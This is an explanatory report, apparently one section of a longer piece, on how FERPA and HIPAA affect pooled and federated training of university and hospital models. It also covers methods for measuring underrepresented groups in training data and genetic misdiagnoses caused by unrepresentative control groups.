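In a letter to college presidents, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) replied that the matching appeared to combine directory information with other details, which would require students' consent. It called the studies exception "narrowly construed" and said that, on a preliminary analysis, the study did not appear to qualify. Tufts University's *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) defended the study, arguing in part that its findings help colleges improve instruction.

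The letter does not specify which condition the study failed. A dropout model is easier than a voting study to justify as a predictive test or a way to improve teaching, so it might qualify even under a narrow reading. The politics of the case also make it a poor guide to ordinary research. The U.S. Department of Education opened its investigation after reports that student data had gone to political organizations, and its announcement was about protecting elections.

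Still, the Department advised colleges not to use the study's data during the investigation, before any final ruling. The Clearinghouse then ended its part in the study without giving a reason, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. A joint project that depends on one data supplier could stop just as suddenly. The universities could lower that risk by naming the permitted purpose in their agreement and asking the Department's privacy office about it before they share anything.

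### Audits and evaluations by a state agency

Under section 99.35, a state or local educational authority can obtain identifiable records to audit or evaluate an education program that receives federal or state support. It can appoint outside researchers as its authorized representatives under a written agreement much like the one required for studies. For example, a state higher education agency could evaluate a retention program at all the state's public universities and have researchers build a dropout model as part of the evaluation.

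The universities cannot use the exception on their own, because only an educational authority or certain federal officials can appoint the researchers. The model must also serve the evaluation. The researchers would need another legal basis to use the same records later to study something else.

### De-identified records and linking codes

A university can release student records for any purpose once it has removed all personally identifiable information. Section 99.31(b) also requires it to make a "reasonable determination" that nobody could identify a student, taking into account other releases and other reasonably available information.

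Small groups make this difficult. Suppose the university releases grades along with each student's major and whether the student grew up in foster care. If only one nursing student did, and the campus newspaper has profiled her, any reader could find her grades. The university would have to merge the majors into broader categories or leave out foster care, and without that field nobody could run a subgroup test for those students.

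For education research, a university may attach a code to each de-identified record so that researchers can match it to later records from the same source. The university cannot base the code on a Social Security number or other personal information, or reveal how it assigns the codes. Researchers can use the codes to follow a student from year to year at one university, but not between universities. A student who transfers will look like a dropout in the first university's file unless that university records the transfer. To match students across universities, someone must first see identifiable records, which requires consent or an exception. The Department raised this problem with the voting study.

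### How FERPA differs from HIPAA

| | HIPAA | FERPA |
|---|---|---|
| Research on identifiable records without consent | A review board can approve a waiver | The study must fit an exception |
| Records without names but with dates of birth | The hospital can share them for research under a data use agreement | The records are still identifiable, so an exception must apply |
| De-identification | The hospital removes 18 identifiers or gets an expert's finding | The school removes identifying information and makes a reasonable determination |
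| Main penalty | HHS can fine the hospital | The Department of Education can withhold federal funds |

FERPA's de-identification standard is more flexible than HIPAA's, but it gives a university less certainty. FERPA has no checklist that guarantees a file is safe to release, and a file that would pass HIPAA's Safe Harbor method could fail under FERPA if people on campus could still recognize someone in it. But the university can make the decision itself without hiring an expert.

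FERPA also lets each school decide whether a study fits an exception. Many universities assign that decision to their institutional review boards, which may add conditions. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *DoEd* (2026) policy, the board must also find that the research poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without identifiable records. Researchers there cannot de-identify their own students' records, so an official with no part in the research must do it. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that some boards interpret FERPA narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* lists institutions' risk aversion, FERPA and other privacy laws as barriers to education research. Schools, like hospitals, may therefore refuse to share data even when the law allows it.

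Privacy law is a bigger obstacle for schools than for hospitals. When a project needs identifiable records for a purpose outside FERPA's exceptions, a school can share them only with consent.

### Enforcement and reform in 2026

Students and parents cannot sue a school under FERPA, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2002. The Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates complaints, and the Department can withhold funds from a school that refuses to comply. If the office finds that researchers improperly passed on identifiable records or failed to destroy them after a study, the school that supplied the records must deny those researchers access to such records for at least five years. In a study of five universities, a research institute could lose access to data from all five through one such mistake.

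Enforcement has often been slow. Education Week's *Inspector General Blasts Ed Dept on FERPA* (2018) reported that an audit had found a backlog of complaints going back decades. One case took five years to resolve. It involved an online school that had required its 8,000 students to waive their FERPA rights in order to enroll.

In 2026 the office has moved faster on subjects that matter to the administration. Besides the voting study, Cole describes findings against California's education department in January and several Kansas school districts in April. These findings concerned policies on telling parents about a student's gender identity. None of these cases shows how long a university would wait for an answer about a joint model.

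Cole describes a 2025 House bill, H.R. 6860, that would let people sue over FERPA violations and recover attorney's fees. Even if it passed, plaintiffs would probably have to show a concrete injury. A student whose record was used to train a model might struggle to do that if nobody had extracted the record from the model.

### Health records at a university

A student may have some health records covered by HIPAA and others covered by FERPA. If a university hospital treats the general public, HIPAA covers its student patients' records too. FERPA normally covers the records of a campus clinic that the university runs for its students.

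FERPA's definition of education records excludes "treatment records", which include many of the clinic's files. A health professional makes these records about a student who is in college or is at least 18, they are used only for treatment, and only the people providing it can see them. HIPAA's definition of PHI excludes them too. But according to the 2019 joint guidance from the two departments, treatment records become education records once a school discloses them for any purpose other than treatment. If the clinic gave its counseling notes to a team building a dropout model, the university would need consent or a FERPA exception.

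### Does federated learning disclose student records?

Local training should be easier to justify under FERPA than under HIPAA, because HIPAA restricts how a hospital uses records internally, while FERPA's consent rule applies only to disclosure. If a university trains a model on its own computers, no outside party gains access to the records. The staff who prepare the data have access, but they can qualify as school officials if the work is part of their jobs. The University of Nevada, Reno counts research that aims to improve teaching as part of a school official's job. An outside company whose engineers can open the records would have to qualify as a contractor.

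The harder question is whether a model update contains personally identifiable information. If it does, universities need consent or an exception to send it, just as they would to send the records. Universities could build a joint model for any purpose, including research that the studies exception does not cover, if the updates contain no such information.

FERPA's regulations do not mention models or updates. The Department of Education last amended the definitions and the list of exceptions in 2011, five years before McMahan and colleagues named federated learning. Its February 2026 letter is about matched student records and does not address models either, so a university must work from the general definition.

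An update is a long list of numbers, and a reasonable person on campus could not identify a student from it. That favors treating it as de-identified, especially if the university trained a small model on all 4,000 records. But the university must also consider other reasonably available information, which could include software for recovering training records from updates. If such software worked on the project's model, it would be hard to argue that the university had reasonably determined the update was de-identified. The risk of identifying a student would also be greater if the university sent a separate update for its 30 students from foster care, even though that might help the project serve them better.

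Under the rule on multiple releases, a university that sends an update in each of 100 rounds should also assess all 100 updates together, along with the finished model. One update might reveal little and the whole series much more.

Universities whose project fits the studies exception can avoid relying on this argument by treating updates as identifiable. Their agreement should list the updates among the information they will disclose and name the organization that runs the server. It should also allow that organization to send the global model to the other universities on their behalf, because FERPA otherwise bars recipients from passing on identifiable information. The organization must delete the stored updates when the study ends. The universities will want to keep the global model, so they should test before the study ends whether anyone could recover a student's information from it.

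## Finding out who is missing from the data

A project can find out who is missing from its own records before it asks anyone else to share theirs. HIPAA lets researchers count a hospital's patients while they prepare a study, and a university can count its own students. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the people the model will serve.
2. Compare each group's share of the data with its share of those people.
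3. Count the records in each group, and the cases of the outcome the model predicts.
4. Record how many people have no group label.

### Choosing a comparison population

Training data is often better compared with the people the model will serve than with the general public. A readmission model is used for emergency patients, who differ from their neighbors in age and health. A disease-detection model is used on people who might have the disease, which may be more common in some groups than in others.

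Comparing at more than one level helps show where a group is being missed. *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants* (2024) compares the people in a Midwestern health system's clinical trials with the system's patients and with the region's population, by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and type of insurance. If a group is common among the patients but rare in the trials, the system is losing people at enrollment. If a group is common in the region but rare among the patients, many of its members are not reaching the system. The regional figures cover 12 states, but most of the patients live in Illinois and Wisconsin, so a gap between the patients and the region could partly reflect differences between states.

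Dividing a group's share of the hospital's records by its share of the regional network's patients makes groups easy to compare. Native American patients make up 1.2 percent of the hypothetical hospital's records and 6 percent of the network's patients, a ratio of 0.2. Clinical trial researchers use a similar ratio, dividing a group's share of participants by its share of people with the disease. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023) note in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* that many consider a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 adequate, but that this range seems "somewhat ad hoc".

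A project should also check combinations of traits. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested dropout models at four universities and found performance gaps for combined groups that did not appear when they examined one trait at a time.

### Share and count

Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of a hospital's 10,000 patients, and 1 percent of the group has a certain disease. The hospital has 200 patients from the group, 2 of whom have the disease. Fifty such hospitals together have 10,000 patients from the group, 100 of whom have the disease, but the group still makes up 2 percent of all patients.

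The number of cases from a group limits what a model can learn about that group and how well a project can test the model on it. With 2 cases, the measured sensitivity can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. With 100 cases and a true sensitivity of 80 percent, the result will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true value. But a project cannot use the same cases for training and testing, and if it trains on 80 and tests on 20, the margin grows to about 18 points.

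The group's share of the data affects how much it influences training. If the group also makes up 2 percent of the people the model will serve, it is not underrepresented in the fifty hospitals' data, though the model may still work better for the other 98 percent. If the group makes up 6 percent of those people, adding eight similar hospitals would contribute 16 cases and leave its share at 2 percent. Adding eight hospitals of the same size where the group makes up 30 percent of patients would contribute 240 cases and raise its share to 5.9 percent.

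### Missing labels

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has no race on file for 1,000 of its 10,000 patients, and 120 of the other 9,000 are Native American. The true share could be anywhere from 1.2 to 11.2 percent, so the hospital could not tell whether it was below or above the network's 6 percent. Reporting that range is better than leaving out the unlabeled records, which would give a single figure of 1.3 percent but would assume that labels are missing equally often in every group.

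A university may know that a student grew up in foster care only because the student mentioned it, perhaps on a financial aid form. A blank field could mean "no" or "never asked", so the university should count students with a blank field separately if it can.

Demographic labels can also be lost between the hospital and the researcher. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* (2024) examined the largest public repository of cancer scans. Fewer than half of its studies included any demographic information, fewer than a third gave race, and fewer than a quarter gave ethnicity. Many had NIH funding, which requires researchers to report participants' race, ethnicity and sex, so the researchers may have collected the labels but left them out of the public files. Asking the original hospitals for labels could be much cheaper than recruiting new hospitals.

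### Measuring the distance from the census

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is an open archive of medical images that began with COVID-19. By April 2023 it had images of more than 55,000 patients from nine sites. Whitney and colleagues compared those patients with the 2020 census using the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which reduces the differences across all groups in a category, such as race, to one number. A distance of 0 means each group's share is the same in both populations, and 1 means the two populations have no groups in common.

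Write *S(x)* for group *x*'s share of the data, *T(x)* for its share of the comparison population, and *M(x)* for the average of the two. Then

$$D_{KL}(S\|M) = \sum_x S(x)\,\log_2 \frac{S(x)}{M(x)}$$

measures how far the data are from the average, and the same formula with *T* in place of *S* does this for the comparison population. The distance is

$$JSD = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(S\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(T\|M)}$$

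For the hypothetical hospital and the regional network, with two groups, the shares are:

| Group | Hospital's data (*S*) | Network's patients (*T*) | Average (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Everyone else | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.964 |

For the hospital, the two terms of the sum are 0.012 × log₂(0.012/0.036) = −0.01902 and 0.988 × log₂(0.988/0.964) = 0.03505, which add up to 0.01603. For the network, they are 0.04422 and −0.03419, which add up to 0.01003. The average of the two sums is 0.01303, and its square root is 0.114.

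There is no accepted cut-off between a good distance and a bad one, so the measure is more useful for tracking an archive as it grows or comparing possible partners. It also doesn't show whether a group is overrepresented or underrepresented. A hospital with 6 percent Native American patients in a network with 1.2 percent would also score 0.114. In MIDRC, Black patients made up a substantially larger share than in the census, which increases the distance just as a shortage would.

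A small group can be missing entirely and barely change the distance. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population and none of the data, the distance is only 0.07. Whitney and colleagues summed only over groups present in both populations, which would lower the distance in this example to 0.004. A project looking for missing groups should include every group in the sum and also check each group's ratio.

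Missing labels also distort the distance. The researchers compared MIDRC's COVID-19 patients with national case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as well. Race was missing for about 10 percent of MIDRC patients and over 30 percent of the CDC cases, and ethnicity was missing for over 40 percent of the CDC cases. The missing ethnicity labels probably caused much of the apparent difference in ethnicity. The study did not cover income, rural residence or type of hospital, so it could not show, for example, whether MIDRC underrepresented rural patients. MIDRC (2024) has since developed a Diversity Calculator for comparing data sets with the census and the CDC's COVID-19 figures.

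### Why an institution's records leave groups out

Distance keeps some people out of an institution's records. The Nathan Kline Institute, north of New York City, recruited volunteers for a study of the aging brain from four nearby counties. According to *A longitudinal resource for mapping interindividual variation in the aging connectome* (2026), people who lived closer to the institute were more likely to enroll. Willingness to volunteer may also have affected who enrolled. Of the 348 participants, 71 percent were female, compared with 51 percent of the US population.

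People who live near a hospital can be missing from its data because of their insurance status. A hospital that accepts few patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, will have few records of them. Uninsured people may put off care until an emergency, so a hospital may have records of their emergency visits but not the earlier history that a model needs.

Specialist centers depend on other doctors to diagnose and refer patients. *Assessing racial differences in North American hereditary hemorrhagic telangiectasia study recruitment* (2025) describes 67 people from the San Francisco Bay Area who enrolled in a study of an inherited blood vessel disorder through a university center. White people made up 80.6 percent of the recruits, compared with 42.4 percent of the area's population. Asian people made up 6 percent of the recruits and 23 percent of the population,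 and none of the recruits were Black. Some patients may never have been diagnosed or referred, and others may have declined to enroll. The census comparison cannot separate these causes or rule out that the disorder is more common in some groups.

Universities have similar filters. A dropout model can learn only from students whom the university admitted and who could afford to enroll.

The reason a group is missing from the data determines whether a joint project can help. If Native American patients in the region go to a different hospital, that hospital has their records and could join a federation. If they cannot get care anywhere, no hospital has their records, and the project would have to collect new data.

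### What audits of medical AI have found

The best-known US audit, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), looked at where patients lived. It reviewed 74 studies published from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic algorithms on US patients. The researchers could identify the location of at least one group of patients in 56 of them. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14 and Pennsylvania, the next state, in five. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that 71 percent of those 56 studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60 percent used patients only from those states.

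Thirty-four states did not appear, including Alaska, New Mexico, Oklahoma and South Dakota, where Native Americans make up an unusually large share of the population. But the other 18 studies used only multistate groups of patients, which may have included people from some of those states. The audit counted studies rather than patients, and it did not test whether the algorithms performed worse in the absent states. A data set from California alone could be racially diverse and still include few rural Southerners.

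These figures describe research that is at least seven years old, but newer reviews also find large gaps. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) found that about 75 percent of public abdominal CT datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe. In a 2026 review of AI tools in clinical use, Chen and colleagues found that 95.1 percent of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones. Within leading countries such as China and the United States, most of the groups came from affluent regions or cities. Of the 83 studies that reported patients' sex, 53 had a moderate or high imbalance, and men were the majority in 26 of those, so women were not consistently the missing group.

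Many studies report too little for anyone to check who is missing from their data. Chen and colleagues found 510 suitable studies but excluded 339 because they gave incomplete information on the patients or the tool's performance. In the 2025 review *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84 percent of studies worldwide did not report the race or ethnicity of the people in their training data, nearly twice the proportion among US studies. Gender was not reported in 31 percent of studies worldwide and 23 percent of US studies. Only 16 percent of the models used openly available data, so outsiders usually cannot look up the missing details.

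### Models that move between schools

Education has fewer audits of who is in the training data. Researchers have instead taken models trained on one group of students and tested them on another. Gardner and colleagues summarize a 2014 study by Ocumpaugh and colleagues of software that detects emotional states, such as boredom, in students using a computer tutor. Models trained on one population did not work well on another, especially when the new students were rural.

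A later study by Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found much less of a problem. It grouped 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform by demographics and by how they used the platform. Models that detected emotions in one group worked about as well in the others, though models trained for a particular group had a small advantage. A representation gap is therefore a reason to run a subgroup test, but does not prove the model will fail.

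Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014) trained a model at a liberal arts college to identify students at academic risk, then tried it at two community colleges and two historically Black institutions. At the first college, 16 percent of students received Pell Grants, federal aid for students in financial need, compared with 44 to 78 percent at the others. According to Gardner and colleagues, the model's recall, or sensitivity, was 85 percent at the first college and averaged 75 percent at the others, ranging from 61 to 84 percent. The model therefore missed 15 of every 100 at-risk students at the first college and an average of 25 at the others.

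Gardner and colleagues think the model is still useful in practice, particularly for colleges that cannot afford to build their own. The colleges also differed in their courses and teaching, so the lower recall cannot be attributed to income or race alone. Testing the model on subgroups within each college would help separate these explanations.

### Privacy law or the location of research

HIPAA applies in every state, so it cannot by itself explain why 22 of the studies in the 2020 audit used patients from California and none had an identifiable group from Florida. *Bulk of clinical AI systems' data comes from just 3 states*, in Becker's Hospital Review, points to where researchers work as an explanation. Many are at prestigious coastal medical centers and can use those centers' records. Kaushal said the data sets all seemed to come from "the Stanfords and UCSFs and Mass Generals".

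Researchers have also assembled much broader collections under the same federal law. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2021) used brain scans from 44 states and 204 cities, though only to test a model, not train it. MIDRC pools images that hospitals have de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method. *PANCDetect* (2025), a project on detecting pancreatic cancer early, used records from OneFlorida+, a network that covers about 26 million patients at 72 hospitals in Florida, Alabama, Georgia and Arkansas. All four states were among the 34 absent from the 2020 audit. But OneFlorida+ supplied health records, and the audit dealt mainly with algorithms that read images, so the project doesn't prove that suitable scans were available in those states.

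Privacy law still contributes to the gaps in the data because it makes another hospital's records harder to use than one's own. A researcher at Stanford can often work with Stanford's records after one local review, while adding a hospital in Mississippi may require a second review and a data use agreement. The law therefore encourages researchers to use local patients' data, so which patients are included depends on where the researchers work. *Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*, by Kaushal's team in Scientific American, names privacy law as one reason that data stay in silos, along with incompatible record systems, public distrust and competition. It cites a study in which hospitals that shared data were more likely to lose patients to local rivals.

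None of these sources measures how much each cause contributes. The concentration in three states seems to result mainly from where research takes place, with privacy law making it harder to correct. In education, the law probably explains more, because FERPA has no general research exception. But Gardner and colleagues spent a year working with four universities to put their student records into a common format, which they would have needed to do even if FERPA had allowed them to pool all the records.

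To find the cause in its own case, a project can ask hospitals that treat the missing group why they have not taken part in research. If their lawyers refuse to release records, federated learning may solve the problem. If they have no research staff or their records are in an unusable format, they will need money and technical help before they can join a federation. A network of only the large coastal research centers could comply fully with HIPAA and still have few patients from the 34 absent states.

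## How genetic disease models fail people missing from the data

Laboratories interpret a genetic test by comparing the patient's DNA with findings from earlier studies. If those studies included few people who shared the patient's ancestry, the laboratory can mistake a harmless difference for the cause of a disease. A Boston laboratory made this mistake with several patients it tested for an inherited heart condition between 2005 and 2007. Newer tools that predict disease from DNA can also work less well for people without European ancestry, but the gap varies widely between tools.

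### Telling harmful variants from harmless ones

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a standard reference sequence. A pathogenic variant causes disease, and a benign variant does not. People have two copies of most genes, so a group of 200 people has 400 copies of each. If four of those copies contain a variant, its allele frequency in that group is 1 percent.

To find out whether a variant is pathogenic, researchers look for it in patients and in a control group, usually people without the disease. They suspect a variant if several patients have it and no controls do. A variant that is common in healthy people is unlikely to cause a rare and serious disease.

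Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can kill young athletes, affects about 1 in 500 people. Suppose 3 percent of a population carries a genetic variant. Even if everyone with the disease had that variant, only 1 in 15 carriers would be ill, so the variant alone could not be a strong cause. A laboratory can reason this way only if it knows how common the variant is in that population.

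### Five variants common among Black Americans

In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (2016), Manrai, Funke and colleagues studied variants that an expert-curated database listed as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Earlier researchers had found 94 of them in public DNA data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans, who carried them far more often than such a rare disease could explain. Five variants accounted for about 74 percent of this misclassified variation. All five were more common in Black Americans, with allele frequencies of 1.5 to 14.9 percent, compared with 0.01 to 1.5 percent in white Americans. About 27 percent of Black Americans carried the most common one.

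The researchers then searched the Boston laboratory's records and found seven patients whose reports from 2005 to 2007 listed one of two of these variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five of the seven had African ancestry, and the laboratory had no ancestry on file for the other two. Only 8 percent of the laboratory's patients were Black. Six other patients had reports that listed one of the two variants as uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

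Seven patients at one laboratory are too few to estimate how often such errors happen. Most of the 13 patients also had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so the laboratory was usually wrong about what caused their illness, not whether they were ill. The cause still matters because doctors use it to decide which relatives need monitoring.

Suppose a woman with the disease has a pathogenic variant that the test missed, and her report wrongly lists a benign variant as the cause. If she inherited each variant from a parent with one copy, and the two are inherited independently, each of her siblings has a 1 in 4 chance of having only the benign variant. That sibling could face years of unnecessary heart checks and needless advice to give up sports. Each sibling also has a 1 in 4 chance of having only the pathogenic variant, in which case doctors would tell an at-risk person not to worry.

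Manrai and colleagues write that a false result can make an implanted defibrillator seem more useful than it is for someone without a firm diagnosis, such as a young athlete with a slightly thickened heart and a family history of sudden death. Correcting the report later can cause confusion and distrust. The available records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families in this case.

### How many Black controls would have caught the error

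One of the two misreported variants, G278E in the gene *MYBPC3*, has an allele frequency of 0.0157 in Black Americans and 0.000122 in white Americans. Suppose a control group has *n* people, a share *f* of whom are Black and the rest white. It then contains 2*nf* copies of the gene from Black controls and 2*n*(1 − *f*) from white controls. The chance that at least one copy has the variant is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0157)^{2nf}\,(1 - 0.000122)^{2n(1-f)}$$

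If 10 percent of 200 controls are Black and the rest are white, the sample has 40 gene copies from Black controls and 360 from white controls. The chance that none of these copies has the variant is 0.531 × 0.957 = 0.508, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 49 percent.

| Black share of controls | Chance of seeing the variant, 100 controls | Chance of seeing the variant, 200 controls |
|---|---|---|
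| 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 29% | 49% |
| 20% | 48% | 73% |
| 100% | 96% | 99.8% |

The formula agrees with simulations by Manrai and colleagues, who report a 50 percent chance for 200 controls of whom 10 percent are Black. It also matches the 48 percent chance they report of ruling out a benign variant with an allele frequency of 0.5 percent using a public data set of 66 people of Mexican ancestry.

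The French study that first linked G278E to the disease had 100 controls. If all of them were of European ancestry, the chance of seeing the variant among them was about 2 percent. Most of the patients were of European origin, but some had African ancestry. A harmless variant common in people of African ancestry could therefore appear among the patients but not the controls.

Under the formula, one observation of a variant is enough to rule it out as a cause of disease. In practice, a laboratory might want more evidence, because some people carry a pathogenic variant without becoming ill.

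Even so, a control group needs far fewer people from a given population than a predictive model does. The hypothetical hospital's 120 Native American patients include only 12 who returned within a month, too few to train a reliable readmission model for them. But if the hospital sequenced the DNA of all 120, it would have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one copy of a variant with an allele frequency of 0.5 percent in Native Americans.

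### Whether separate records caused the errors

Privacy law does not explain these errors. HIPAA did not apply to four of the five original studies because they took place outside the United States. The US study appeared in 2002, and hospitals did not have to comply with the HIPAA Privacy Rule until April 2003.

| Gene and variant | Country of original study | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
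| *TNNT2* K247R | Spain | 30 | 200 |
| *OBSCN* R4344Q | Japan | 144 | 288 |
| *TNNI3* P82S | United States | 31 | 85 |
| *MYBPC3* G278E | France | 197 | 100 |
| *JPH2* G505S | Japan | 195 | 236 |

The control groups included too few people of African ancestry, if any. Japanese controls may suit a study of Japanese patients, but they cannot show that a variant is common among Black Americans.

Sharing data helped expose the errors, which were found using DNA data from a public, central pool. But corrections spread slowly. In 2016 the database still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing, although all five were benign under the Boston laboratory's rules. Manrai and colleagues recommended that laboratories share de-identified test results. The case is good evidence that unrepresentative data can harm patients, but it is not evidence that HIPAA made the data unrepresentative.

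### Uncertain results by ancestry

When laboratories lack the evidence to call a variant pathogenic or benign, they report a variant of uncertain significance. Doctors generally should not base treatment on such a result. Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026) write in *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels* that it can still cause anxiety and occasionally leads to unnecessary surgery.

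People of non-European ancestry have more genetic variants whose effect on disease is uncertain. Dawood, Fayer and colleagues (2024), in *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations*, compared about 207,000 people of non-European ancestry with about 214,000 of European ancestry. Those of non-European ancestry averaged 29.8 uncertain variants each in genes linked to disease, compared with 24.3 for those of European ancestry. The difference appeared in every medical specialty they examined.

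Farooqi and colleagues looked at test results from 597 cancer patients in Los Angeles, half of whom had at least one uncertain variant. They estimated each patient's ancestry from DNA and adjusted for the number of genes tested, the laboratory and the year. The table compares each group's odds of an uncertain result with those of patients of mainly European ancestry. If half the European group had an uncertain result, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that two-thirds of the other group did.

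| Main genetic ancestry | Patients | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 79 | 2.06 | 1.20–3.53 |
| Middle Eastern | 56 | 1.92 | 1.03–3.56 |
| African | 22 | 2.48 | 0.96–6.42 |
| Indigenous American | 160 | 1.41 | 0.92–2.17 |

The intervals for African and Indigenous American ancestry include 1, so those differences could be due to chance. The study had only 22 patients of mainly African ancestry, too few to measure even a large difference precisely.

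The choice of labels also affected the findings. The clinic's race and ethnicity categories had no Middle Eastern group, so a subgroup test based on them would have missed one of the two clearest differences. Patients who identified as Hispanic had almost the same odds as non-Hispanic white patients (odds ratio 0.98). But Hispanic patients vary widely in how much Indigenous American, European and African ancestry they have, so a single label can hide differences among them.

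Laboratories also recognize fewer pathogenic variants in some groups. *The frequency of pathogenic variation in the All of Us cohort* (2024), a study of participants in a US research program, reports known pathogenic variants in 2.26 percent of those with European ancestry, 1.62 percent of those with African ancestry and 1.32 percent of those with Latino ancestry. The study attributes the differences mostly to gaps in knowledge, though some may reflect real differences in disease. If the true rate were 2.26 percent in every group, laboratories would be missing 64 carriers in every 10,000 people with African ancestry and 94 in every 10,000 with Latino ancestry.

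Not every clinic finds fewer genetic causes in its minority patients. *Practice-Based Insights into Adult Genetics* (2025) reports that 25.8 percent of Black patients and 23.0 percent of white patients at one practice had a positive result. Unlike participants in *All of Us*, patients usually come to such a practice because a doctor suspects a genetic disease, so its results depend on whom doctors refer as well as on what laboratories know.

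More DNA data will not settle every uncertain variant. Sequencing more people helps laboratories recognize common harmless variants, but it also turns up new rare ones. *'Truthsets' for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays* (2026), from a UK expert group, says that the number of rare variants with too little evidence to classify is still increasing, especially for people of non-European ancestry.

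Laboratory experiments can help classify variants whose effects are uncertain. Researchers put nearly every possible small change to a gene into cells, then measure how each one affects the cells. Dawood and colleagues used results from such experiments on *BRCA1*, *TP53* and *PTEN* to reclassify uncertain variants. They reclassified a larger share of the variants found in people of non-European ancestry than of those found in people of European ancestry, enough to offset the original disparity in these genes. The experiments can cover variants that no patient in any database has, so they could reduce the disparity without more hospital records.

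### Software that predicts which variants are harmful

Laboratories also use variant effect predictors, models that score how likely a variant is to cause harm. Many focus on missense variants, which change one building block of a protein. Some predictors are trained on variants that experts have labeled pathogenic or benign. Others are trained on the proteins of many species, on the assumption that changes rarely found across species are more likely to be harmful.

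Researchers disagree about whether models that predict which genetic variants cause disease are less accurate for some ancestries. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) cites a comparison across 14 ancestry groups in which models trained on clinical labels called too many variants pathogenic in non-European populations, while those trained without human population data performed well.

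*Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) presents popEVE, a predictor designed to avoid this problem. It combines evolutionary data with human DNA data, but it uses the human data only to check whether a variant appears at all, so a variant found in one person counts the same as one found in thousands. The paper cites an independent analysis in which popEVE showed minimal bias toward European ancestry, while three leading predictors, AlphaMissense, BayesDel and REVEL, showed significant bias.

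Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about several widely used predictors, including AlphaMissense and REVEL, in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*. They found that predictors are more accurate on very rare variants. Databases contain more very rare variants from people of European ancestry because they include far more people from that group.

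A made-up example shows how this can create an apparent gap. Suppose a predictor correctly classifies 95 percent of very rare variants and 80 percent of less rare ones, whatever the person's ancestry. If very rare variants make up 80 percent of the European test set and 40 percent of the African one, its overall accuracy will be 92 percent for European ancestry and 86 percent for African ancestry.

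When Hoffing and colleagues combined all variants, nearly all of their 15 comparisons between European and other ancestries showed a significant difference in AUC. When they compared variants of similar frequency, only 5 of 42 comparisons did. This suggests that much of the apparent bias came from the mix of variants in the test. But they acknowledge that frequency estimates are less accurate for smaller populations, so some variants may have been in the wrong frequency range.

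A predictor that is equally accurate for variants of the same frequency can still leave some patients with more uncertainty than others. In the same study, people of African ancestry averaged 161 rare missense variants in disease-related genes, compared with 94 for people of European ancestry. With more variants to interpret, a laboratory is likely to leave more of them unresolved.

Testing predictors is also harder when few variants have reliable labels. In *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines*, Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues (2025) tested 54 predictors on DNA from 50 Southern African men and 50 men of European ancestry, all with prostate cancer. ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications, classified 39 of the variants found in the African men as pathogenic, compared with 99 in the men of European ancestry.

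The results depended on the labels used. With labels generated from clinical guidelines, average sensitivity was 66 percent for the African men's variants and 71 percent for the European men's. With ClinVar's labels, the figures were 77 and 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A laboratory should therefore test its chosen predictor on its own patient groups and check where the labels came from.

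### How a polygenic score works

Many common diseases, such as type 2 diabetes, depend on a large number of variants that each have a small effect. A polygenic score combines these effects into one number. To build one, researchers start with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which measures variants across the DNA of many people and estimates how much each extra copy of a variant changes a trait or the risk of a disease. The score for a new person is then

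$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

where *x_j* is the number of copies of variant *j* that the person has (0, 1 or 2) and *β_j* is the weight from the study. Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02. Someone with two copies of the first and one copy of each of the others scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.23. Real scores may use a million variants or more, and researchers usually adjust the weights to reduce noise and avoid counting the same effect twice.

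These weights often work poorly in people whose ancestry differs from that of the study's participants. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026) describe several reasons in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*.

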